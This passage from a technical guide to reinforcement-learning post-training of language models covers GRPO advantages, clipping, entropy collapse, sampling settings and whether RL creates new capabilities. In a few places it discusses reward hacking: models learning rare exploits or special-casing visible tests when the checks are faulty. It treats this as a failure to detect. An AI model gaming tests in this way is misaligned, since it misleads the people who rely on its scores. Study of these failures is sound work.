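$R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, $G$ is the group size, and the most likely answer has rank 0. He and colleagues set $\beta_{\text{rank}}$ to 0.25. Suppose a group of eight has four correct answers, at ranks 0, 1, 2 and 7. Ordinary GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1. With the unlikeliness reward, the most likely answer gets +0.80 and the least likely gets +1.33. He and colleagues skip groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, so differences in likelihood alone never cause an update.

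Taking more updates per batch also helped. He et al. think common proofs reach the clipping limit first, so the later updates act on the rare ones. Clipping would then help rare proofs, the opposite of the concern in *DAPO*. Both could be true, because *DAPO* looked at single tokens while He et al. ranked whole proofs.

| Training | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 7,860 |
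| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one update | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates | 8,065 |

The last three runs also had a stronger KL penalty. On its own, that penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the original model. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. A second update added about 70 seconds to a step of roughly 190 seconds, and training became unstable with four updates.

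The unlikeliness reward favours any rare answer that passes the check. In Lean, such an answer is a valid proof, but in a programming task with faulty tests, a rare exploit would get the same bonus. Longer answers also tend to be less probable, so the reward could encourage length. The proofs in these experiments had at most 512 tokens, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method works for long chains of reasoning.

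### Two checks for a real run

A run's overall clip rate can hide a strong effect on rare tokens. If 2% of tokens have a probability below 0.1 and clipping affects 5% of those, the overall rate is only 0.1%, about what Chen and colleagues measured.

Clipping rates are more informative when tokens are grouped by the probability the sampler gave them, for example below 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5, and above 0.5. The two rates to log for each group are the share of positive-advantage tokens that hit the upper limit and the share of negative-advantage tokens that hit the lower one. The first update on fresh samples should show no clipping. Any clipping there is probably caused by numerical mismatch.

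The probability ratios of rare tokens move more easily, so a high clipping rate among them doesn't prove that clipping is doing harm. If a short comparison run with a higher upper limit improves pass@k at large $k$ or the rate of a wanted behaviour, the old limit was probably too tight.

The second check is a control run with random rewards, which the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. The control should use the same starting model, prompts, number of updates and clipping as the real run. Tossing a fair coin for each reward is the simplest choice, but it gives almost every group of 16 a mix of successes and failures. In a real run, many groups are all right or all wrong and contribute nothing, so more groups contribute to the updates in the coin-toss run.

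Shuffling the real rewards among the rollouts of each prompt should be a closer match. It keeps the number of successes in each group, so it still favours prompts of medium difficulty, but the rewards no longer depend on which answers are correct.

One control run isn't enough. If a quarter of random-reward runs produce a large gain, a set of three runs will include no such gain 42% of the time, and a set of eight will include none 10% of the time. The starting model should also be tested with several prompts, since a poor prompt can make ordinary training look more effective than it is.

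The comparison between real and shuffled rewards should measure how often each behaviour occurs, as well as accuracy. If special-casing of tests becomes just as common with shuffled rewards as with real ones, its association with high scores probably didn't cause the increase. If it becomes more common only with real rewards, the scoring procedure is the first thing to fix.

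## When every rollout is the same

If all the rollouts in a GRPO group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. This can happen to most of the rollouts that an RL run generates and scores.

The rewards in such a group contribute nothing to training, but the group can still affect it through the KL penalty, if the run has one. Updates from other prompts can also change the model's answers to this prompt.

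### How often a group has mixed results

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
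| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A prompt that the model almost always solves is therefore as uninformative as one it almost never solves. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, so fewer prompts contributed to each update. If 60% of the groups in a batch of 512 prompts have uniform scores, only 205 prompts contribute to the gradient, which makes it noisier.

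The advantages vanish only if all the scores are exactly equal. Suppose all 16 answers are correct, but one loses 0.01 points for its length. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones. Mroueh analyses a version that adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root. With a constant of 0.00001, the advantage would still be −2.35. A minor length or style penalty can therefore dominate the updates on prompts the model has already mastered.

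### Identical answers and identical scores

A policy can produce varied answers that all get the same score. Sixteen different wrong proofs all score 0, just like sixteen copies of one wrong proof. The two cases need different remedies, so it helps to count the distinct answers in each group with uniform scores.

| Group | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, all correct | The model has mastered the prompt and settled on one solution | Replace the prompt with a harder one |
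| Different answers, all correct | The model has mastered the prompt and still varies its solutions | Sample the prompt less often |
| Same answer, all wrong | The policy is nearly deterministic | Supervised examples, or an earlier checkpoint |
| Different answers, all wrong | The prompt is too hard, or the scorer is faulty | Check the scorer, then draw more rollouts or use easier prompts |

A run can also fail on almost every prompt at once. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly all answers failed, most updates carried no reward signal that could have helped the model recover.

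### Why more samples may not be enough

A group can have uniform scores through bad luck, but there is also a problem that perfect sampling would not solve. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient, averaged over infinitely many rollouts, is small whenever the rewards hardly vary:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

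$V(x)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$, $L$ the answer length in tokens, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its weights. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish even if the model's reward is far from the best possible. PPO has a similar bound, with an extra term for how far the learner has moved from the sampler.

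The cause is the softmax. For a policy with only one right and one wrong answer, the expected gradient on the right answer's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so at $p = 0.001$ it is only 0.4% of its value at $p = 0.5$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises this ratio only to about 0.8%, averaged over groups of 16, because most groups at $p = 0.001$ contribute nothing.

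Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts where the reward was low on average and barely varied. RL changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others.

Poor sampling could have explained this, so they also built classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient. For some inputs, the model had not learned to give the correct label in pretraining. RL still made little progress on these inputs, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward. In a simplified linear model, they proved that RL needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, whereas SFT needs at most about $\ln(1/\sigma)$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6 for $\sigma = 0.01$.

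The usual ways to encourage exploration didn't help. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, RL reached a training reward of 0.101 with default settings and between 0.044 and 0.077 with higher sampling temperatures. Higher learning rates and entropy bonuses also lowered the reward. Running SFT before RL raised the reward to 0.537. With only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the steps in the SFT phase, RL still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

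The models in these experiments were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Bay and Yearick later replaced the bound with an exact factor for the size of the update in GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. Razin and colleagues treated near-deterministic policies as a special case of their theorem, one that language models would rarely reach, but later work showed that RL itself often pushes models into that state.

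### Entropy collapse

*Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall of the policy's entropy towards zero during training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed it in 11 base models from four families, trained without measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, and more than 90% of both came in the first 800.

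To explain this, they use an approximation for a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits of a softmax policy:

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(y),\, \Delta z(y)\big).$$

Entropy falls if the update mainly raises the logits of likely tokens, and rises if it mainly raises those of unlikely ones. Under the basic policy gradient, the change in a token's logit, $\Delta z$, is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage.

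The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows both effects. At the start, A has a probability of 0.900 and a reward below average. One exact gradient step with a step size of 1 makes A less likely and B more likely, and increases the entropy by about 0.0036. Later, when B is at 0.899 and A is at 0.100, the same kind of step makes B even more likely and reduces the entropy by about 0.0035. Language models mostly behave like the later stage, because the answers they favour tend to be better than the alternatives. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher on easier prompts. Entropy should therefore fall faster when most training prompts are easy.

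A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. In *UloRL* (2025), entropy rose when training on correct answers left out tokens that the model already predicted with high confidence. Yu and colleagues tested the approximation on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, and it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42.

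Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates accuracy $R$ on held-out problems to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at 0. When the constants were fitted to the first 36 steps of Qwen runs, the average error in predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

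The curve describes runs without entropy control. It doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains, because learning to avoid mistakes both raises accuracy and lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues note that other models and off-policy data have produced different patterns.

The paper's remedies also depart from the original relation between entropy and accuracy. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a few high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov raised average accuracy from 45.8% to 50.3%, and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2%. KL-Cov also kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's plateau, where the original curve would predict lower accuracy. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method, and a flat accuracy curve with little entropy left doesn't prove that the model has reached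 its limit.

Entropy is an even weaker guide when comparing different methods. Yu and colleagues trained models of two sizes with six RL objectives, and the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. With an objective called GTPO, the 3-billion-parameter model's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training. The model still scored 61.0% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, up from 48.6% before training. But its pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6%, so the loss of variety showed up only with repeated sampling.

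Most of the runs also had higher token entropy in wrong answers than in right answers to the same questions, though Yu and colleagues used only one seed per method. A fall in average entropy can therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, has lost alternative solutions, or both. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL runs, also describes cases in which low entropy was productive, and recommends reading entropy together with validation results. Logging entropy separately for right and wrong answers, alongside pass@k, is more informative than logging only the average.

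### Sampling settings

The variety in a group also depends on how the sampler picks tokens from the policy's probabilities. With greedy decoding, all 16 rollouts are the same (apart from the numerical differences discussed earlier), so training gets no signal, even if the policy's entropy is high.

*Temperature* divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 sharpen them. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The table applies these settings to the earlier example, treating each answer as a single token.

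| Setting | A | B | C | Groups of 16 that contain C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.000001 | 0.002% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.733 | 0.243 | 0.024 | 33% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.099 | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Top-p can thus hide rare behaviour completely. Yu and colleagues trained with a top-p of 0.95, which would exclude the best answer in this example. *DAPO* used 0.7 for its evaluations, a setting at which the policy looks deterministic. Measurements of how often a rare trait occurs should therefore use temperature 1 without top-p, as well as the settings that users will get.

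Both settings make the data off-policy if the learner ignores them. At temperature 2, the sampler gives C a probability of 0.024. If the learner calculates with temperature 1, it gets 0.001, and the importance ratio is 0.04 before any weight has changed. Some trainers recompute the old probabilities. If they use temperature 1 for both the old and new probabilities, the ratio is exactly 1 and doesn't reveal the mismatch, although the batch contains 24 times as many Cs as the learner's policy would produce.

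To fix this, the learner has to divide its logits by the sampler's temperature. With top-p, it also has to reuse the set of tokens the sampler allowed at each position. If it rebuilt the set from its new weights, the set might exclude a token the sampler had chosen, and that token would then have a probability of zero. With both corrections, the run trains the policy as it behaves at the sampler's temperature and top-p, and the model may behave differently at other settings.

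A higher temperature also only delays entropy collapse, according to earlier evidence cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). One likely reason is that the model can compensate by scaling up its logits, since doubling them all exactly cancels a temperature of 2. In long answers, a high temperature also adds a risk of error at every token.

### Dynamic sampling and its costs

The most widely used remedy for uniform groups is *dynamic sampling*, from *DAPO*. The trainer draws more prompts than it needs, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Dynamic sampling raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any technique in *DAPO*, though it was the last one added.

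Filling the batch can take many extra rollouts. For a variant that keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a success and a failure, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of rollouts as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

Sampling a prompt until it has both a success and a failure takes an average of 3 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5, about 100 at 0.01 and about 1,000 at 0.001. Discarding whole groups of 16 takes about as many rollouts on the hardest prompts. At 0.001, each useful group requires an average of 63 groups, or 1,008 rollouts. Papers usually count only learning steps, but there may be five times as many sampling steps, so a fair comparison of methods should count rollouts or GPU hours.

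*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling does not have to slow synchronous training, because it can fill the time spent waiting for long answers. This argument is weaker for asynchronous systems.

Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the model trains on. For each group sampled, a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 is about 63 times as likely to stay in the batch as one with a rate of 0.001. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty and leaves the hardest ones unsolved.

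Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They calculate that, with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, filtering multiplies the average advantage of wrong answers by 1.92 and leaves that of correct answers almost unchanged. They conclude that the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes instead of using its rare successes. But filtering doesn't change any advantage in the groups it keeps, and the advantages within each group still cancel out. The average for wrong answers grows only because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero.

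Their remedy, which doubles the advantage of correct answers in groups with a success rate below 0.5, may still be useful. On 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, average accuracy was about 5% higher with it than with GRPO, DAPO or GSPO, and pass@k improved too.

### Larger groups and better-chosen prompts

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success, but they don't find more successes per rollout. At a success rate of 0.001, quadrupling the group size from 16 to 64 makes mixed groups about four times as common. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.5, most of the extra rollouts are unnecessary.

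Varying the number of rollouts by prompt is more efficient. *Reinforce-Ada* gives harder prompts a larger sampling budget. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once it has a correct answer. If every attempt fails, it replaces one with an earlier correct answer to the same prompt, when one exists. That answer came from an older policy, so it raises the same problems as any stale rollout.

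Choosing prompts by difficulty avoids much of the waste before sampling starts. With groups of 16, at least 81% of groups have mixed results if the success rate is between 0.1 and 0.9. A trainer can estimate the rate from earlier rounds and sample prompts outside this range less often. But the estimates go out of date as the model improves, and an estimate of zero from 16 attempts is weak evidence, because a prompt with a true success rate of 0.05 fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Retesting hard prompts regularly is therefore better than deleting them, especially if the wanted behaviour appears only on those prompts.

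### When the only success is a lucky guess

Mixed results don't guarantee a useful signal. In a group of 16 with one success, GRPO gives that success an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. The larger advantage helps if the answer contains a rare piece of good reasoning. But Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess gets the same boost, which they call a *spurious advantage*.

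Guessing matters most when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model solves a multiple-choice question with four options by reasoning 5% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It is right in 28.75% of attempts, and reasoning accounts for 17% of those successes. Search agents have a similar problem, because a wasteful or confused search can still end at the right answer.

Maths problems with free-form answers are easier to guess than they seem. In a training set of about 7,500 problems from MATH, Wang and colleagues found that 56% had answers from a small range, such as short integers or simple fractions. Always answering "2" would be right 2.69% of the time, but a model that did this would get no signal, because each group would be all right or all wrong. On problems whose answer is an integer from −10 to 10, however, random guesses from that range would produce at least one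 success in 54% of groups of 16, and dynamic sampling would keep only those groups.

Within a group, GRPO on average favours whichever approach succeeds more often, so one lucky guess doesn't mean that training will favour guessing overall. The risk that it will is greatest on hard problems, where a model might succeed 1% of the time by reasoning and 5% by guessing.

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct answer the same advantage and scales the penalty for wrong ones so that the advantages sum to zero. The table compares it with GRPO for a group of 16, with SignBalance's scale set to 1.

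| Correct answers | GRPO, correct / wrong | SignBalance, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +1 / −0.07 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +1 / −15 |

Both methods have the same ratio between correct and wrong answers, so SignBalance in effect gives less weight to hard prompts and more to easy ones. A single wrong answer on an easy prompt gets a very large penalty, which is risky if the scorer sometimes rejects correct answers.

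With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SignBalance averaged 36.61% on eight maths benchmarks, against 34.24% for GRPO and 36.27% for DAPO. It did better than GRPO on all four benchmarks with few possible answers but scored 3 points lower on MATH-500. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO shrank to about 1 point.

Gan and colleagues give rare successes more weight, while Wang and colleagues give them less. Nobody has compared the two methods directly, and the models differed in size, so it is unclear which is better. A sensible way to choose is to measure how often the model answers training prompts correctly when it can't reason first. If that rate is close to its normal success rate, rare successes should get less weight.

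Inspecting a sample of groups with only one success also helps. For maths, one can change the numbers in the problem and see whether the same approach still works. For programming, running the only passing solution on hidden tests can show whether it solves the task or special-cases the visible tests.

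## Judging whether a run can find the wanted behaviour

When every rollout for a prompt fails, the behaviour may be slightly too rare to appear in a group of that size, or so rare that the run will never produce it. Sampling the starting model before training helps tell these cases apart.

### Sampling the starting model

The check has four steps.

1. Take prompts from the training set and sample the starting model with the run's own temperature, length limit and prompt format.
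2. Count the rollouts that show the wanted behaviour, and read the ones that seem to.
3. Divide by the number of samples to estimate the behaviour's probability $p$.
4. Multiply $p$ by the number of rollouts the run will draw. The result is the number of successes to expect if the model didn't change.

The number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

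If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small sample with no successes therefore proves little. When none of $n$ samples succeeds, Wu and colleagues give the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

| Samples, all failures | Highest plausible probability |
|---|---|
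| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The number of rollouts that could contain the behaviour depends on how many prompts it can occur on. Suppose a run makes 500 updates, each with 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 1,024,000 rollouts. With 8,000 different prompts, each prompt gets 128 rollouts. If the behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000 on every prompt, as a general habit like checking one's work might, it should appear about 100 times. If it has that probability on only one prompt, because it is the solution to that particular problem, the chance that it appears at all is 1.3%.

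The estimate also depends on the sampling settings. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the length limit for the open model gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Difficulty labels from another model are also unreliable. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-5-nano, 32.3% of 15,470 problems moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved".

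When a behaviour is rare, scoring errors can outnumber the real successes. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 should appear about three times in 30,000 rollouts. A scorer that wrongly accepts 0.1% of rollouts would add about 30 false successes, so someone has to read the accepted rollouts.

### The case that RL only sharpens

This estimate is most useful if RL only makes existing answers more frequent, because $p$ then almost entirely determines whether a run can succeed. If RL can also build new answers, which is disputed, a run might succeed even when the estimate suggests it will fail.

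Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The maths models were three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

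In RL training on 2,000 maths problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues also argue from *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. They found that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the starting model, and they take this as evidence that the starting model could already produce them. Two problems are a small sample, and the average can hide a decisive step that the starting model is unlikely to take. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of one in 10,000 raises the perplexity by only about 1%,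 but makes the answer 10,000 times less likely.

Wu and colleagues compared which questions each of the two models solved. They counted a question as solved if at least one sampled answer passed the check, and they gave both models the same number of attempts, between 256 and 16,384 depending on the test.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
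| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B, maths only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, and the same unchanged model is tested twice with 4,096 attempts each, one test will find a solution and the other won't 46% of the time. Chance would produce gains and losses equally often, so it could explain the small difference for Phi-4 but not 163 losses against 36 gains.

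### The case that RL reaches further

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that RL can do more if it runs long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using dynamic sampling, separate upper and lower clipping limits, and a KL penalty whose reference model they reset periodically. They report that long training uncovered strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling".

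Wu and colleagues retested a ProRL model on Reasoning Gym puzzles, focusing on ones that had been hard for the starting model. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | First attempt, before / after | Most attempts tested | Success with that many, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% / 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% / 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% / 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% / 49.2% |
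| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |

The results support both sides. The starting model could solve most of the graph-colouring problems but needed thousands of attempts, while the trained model usually needed one. On Boxnet, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts tested. On family relationships, the trained model was far more reliable but could no longer solve some problems that the starting model could.

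RL doesn't always reduce coverage. *Ring-Zero* reports that pass@1024 rose early in the training of a trillion-parameter model and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This suggests that the model first learns to solve new problems, and later mostly becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve. The plateau also appears in smaller models, and NVIDIA presents a successor to ProRL as a way past it.

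### What pass@k can hide

A model can reach the right answer by guessing, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly would be right on 0.1% of attempts, but it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). The starting model's answers tend to vary more than the trained model's, so guessing could raise its score more.

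Yue and colleagues checked for correct answers reached by guessing. They read the models' answers to the hardest problems they had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On grade-school maths, the starting model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on the easier test, but the AIME sample is too small to show much. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to guess a program that passes all the tests.

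The sampling settings can also favour one model. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which remove more variety from a policy that is already concentrated. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

A model's average score can stay the same even when what it can do changes. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, two models each solved 12 language problems, but only 10 of those problems were solved by both. A developer who cares about a particular behaviour should measure it directly.

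### Why rare solutions disappear

The RL objective itself doesn't explain the lost solutions. Suppose correct answers have a total probability $c$ under the starting model, and a run maximises a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards that model. The best possible policy gives correct answers a probability of

$$c' = \frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-c+c\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $c$ = 0.0001 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the result is 0.69. Wu and colleagues show that this ideal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer, rare or common, by the same factor. Pass@k therefore can't fall for any $k$.

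A real run differs because it reinforces only the answers it samples, which seldom include rare solutions. Much of the sharpening therefore probably comes from finite sampling and shared weights, and better sampling might avoid it.

Li and Liu (2026) propose a definition that fits this view in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They use *accessible support* to mean much the same as effective support. Training *elicits* a capability if it makes an accessible behaviour more reliable, and *creates* one if it makes an inaccessible behaviour accessible. By this definition, the graph-colouring result is elicitation for someone who can draw 4,096 samples per problem, and creation for someone who can draw only two.

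### Building a new strategy from known steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled a model's pretraining to avoid uncertainty about what it already knew. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single applications of such rules.

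The RL task was to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a response could earn it even if its intermediate steps were wrong. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time. They required shortcuts such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, which combines the two rules above.

On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, it mostly improved at single rules. Valid shortcuts began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single rules by about 12,500, so a run that stopped early would have missed the change.

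Training only on successful answers worked faster at first, but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to invalid steps in answers that happened to end correctly. For any feature of an answer, such as a particular step, the direction of GRPO's push depends on

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

where $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, $k^+$ successes contain the feature and $k^-$ failures contain it. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and eight of twelve failures. GRPO discourages it, because it is more common among failures. Imitating the successes would teach the model to repeat it.

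Pretraining determined whether the shortcuts appeared, and knowing the individual rules was not enough. Models that had seen many reductions in a row learned the shortcuts, while a model that had seen about as many reductions in total, but fewer in a row, did much worse.

The researchers then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing difficulty levels, with 16 attempts each. It also applied one type of shortcut that training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases. It had 11 opportunities to use a shortcut with a different structure, replacing "(X and Y) or X" with "X", but never did.

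This is good evidence that RL can build strategies that the starting model almost never produces. However, the problems were out of reach partly because of the length limit, since the starting model could do the steps but had no room to write them all. In the string task, 60% of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, so the model had rewards to learn from while it developed the shortcuts. A run with only the hardest problems would have started with almost no rewards.

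### When the components are there but the solution is not

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes two measurements to make before training. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete, correct solution within a practical budget. *Primitive coverage* is how well the model performs each component skill when told which skill to use and given the right starting point.

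To test the distinction, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. The RL task was to apply a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. The models received different supervised training and then the same 150 GRPO updates, with three seeds each. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL.

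| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

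All three models could perform F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but two of them learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. One hundred examples combining F and G were enough for those two to start learning.

Gemma was the exception: RL worked even though the model had failed all 64 attempts at each of the 150 test problems. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, there was a 64% chance of seeing no successes in the 9,600 test samples, so the initial test was too small to distinguish Gemma from the other two models. Gemma's result is also an average over three seeds, which may have differed a great deal.

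Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage hasn't been shown to predict RL results better than full-solution support alone. The component tests can also mislead. The models trained on F and 300 combined examples failed almost every isolated test of G, although they used G correctly in some complete solutions. A failed component test is therefore a reason to investigate further, because the test itself may be flawed.

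### How hard the barrier is in theory

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the cost of learning depends on the starting model. If it gives the correct answer with probability at least $\alpha$, the number of answers to check grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

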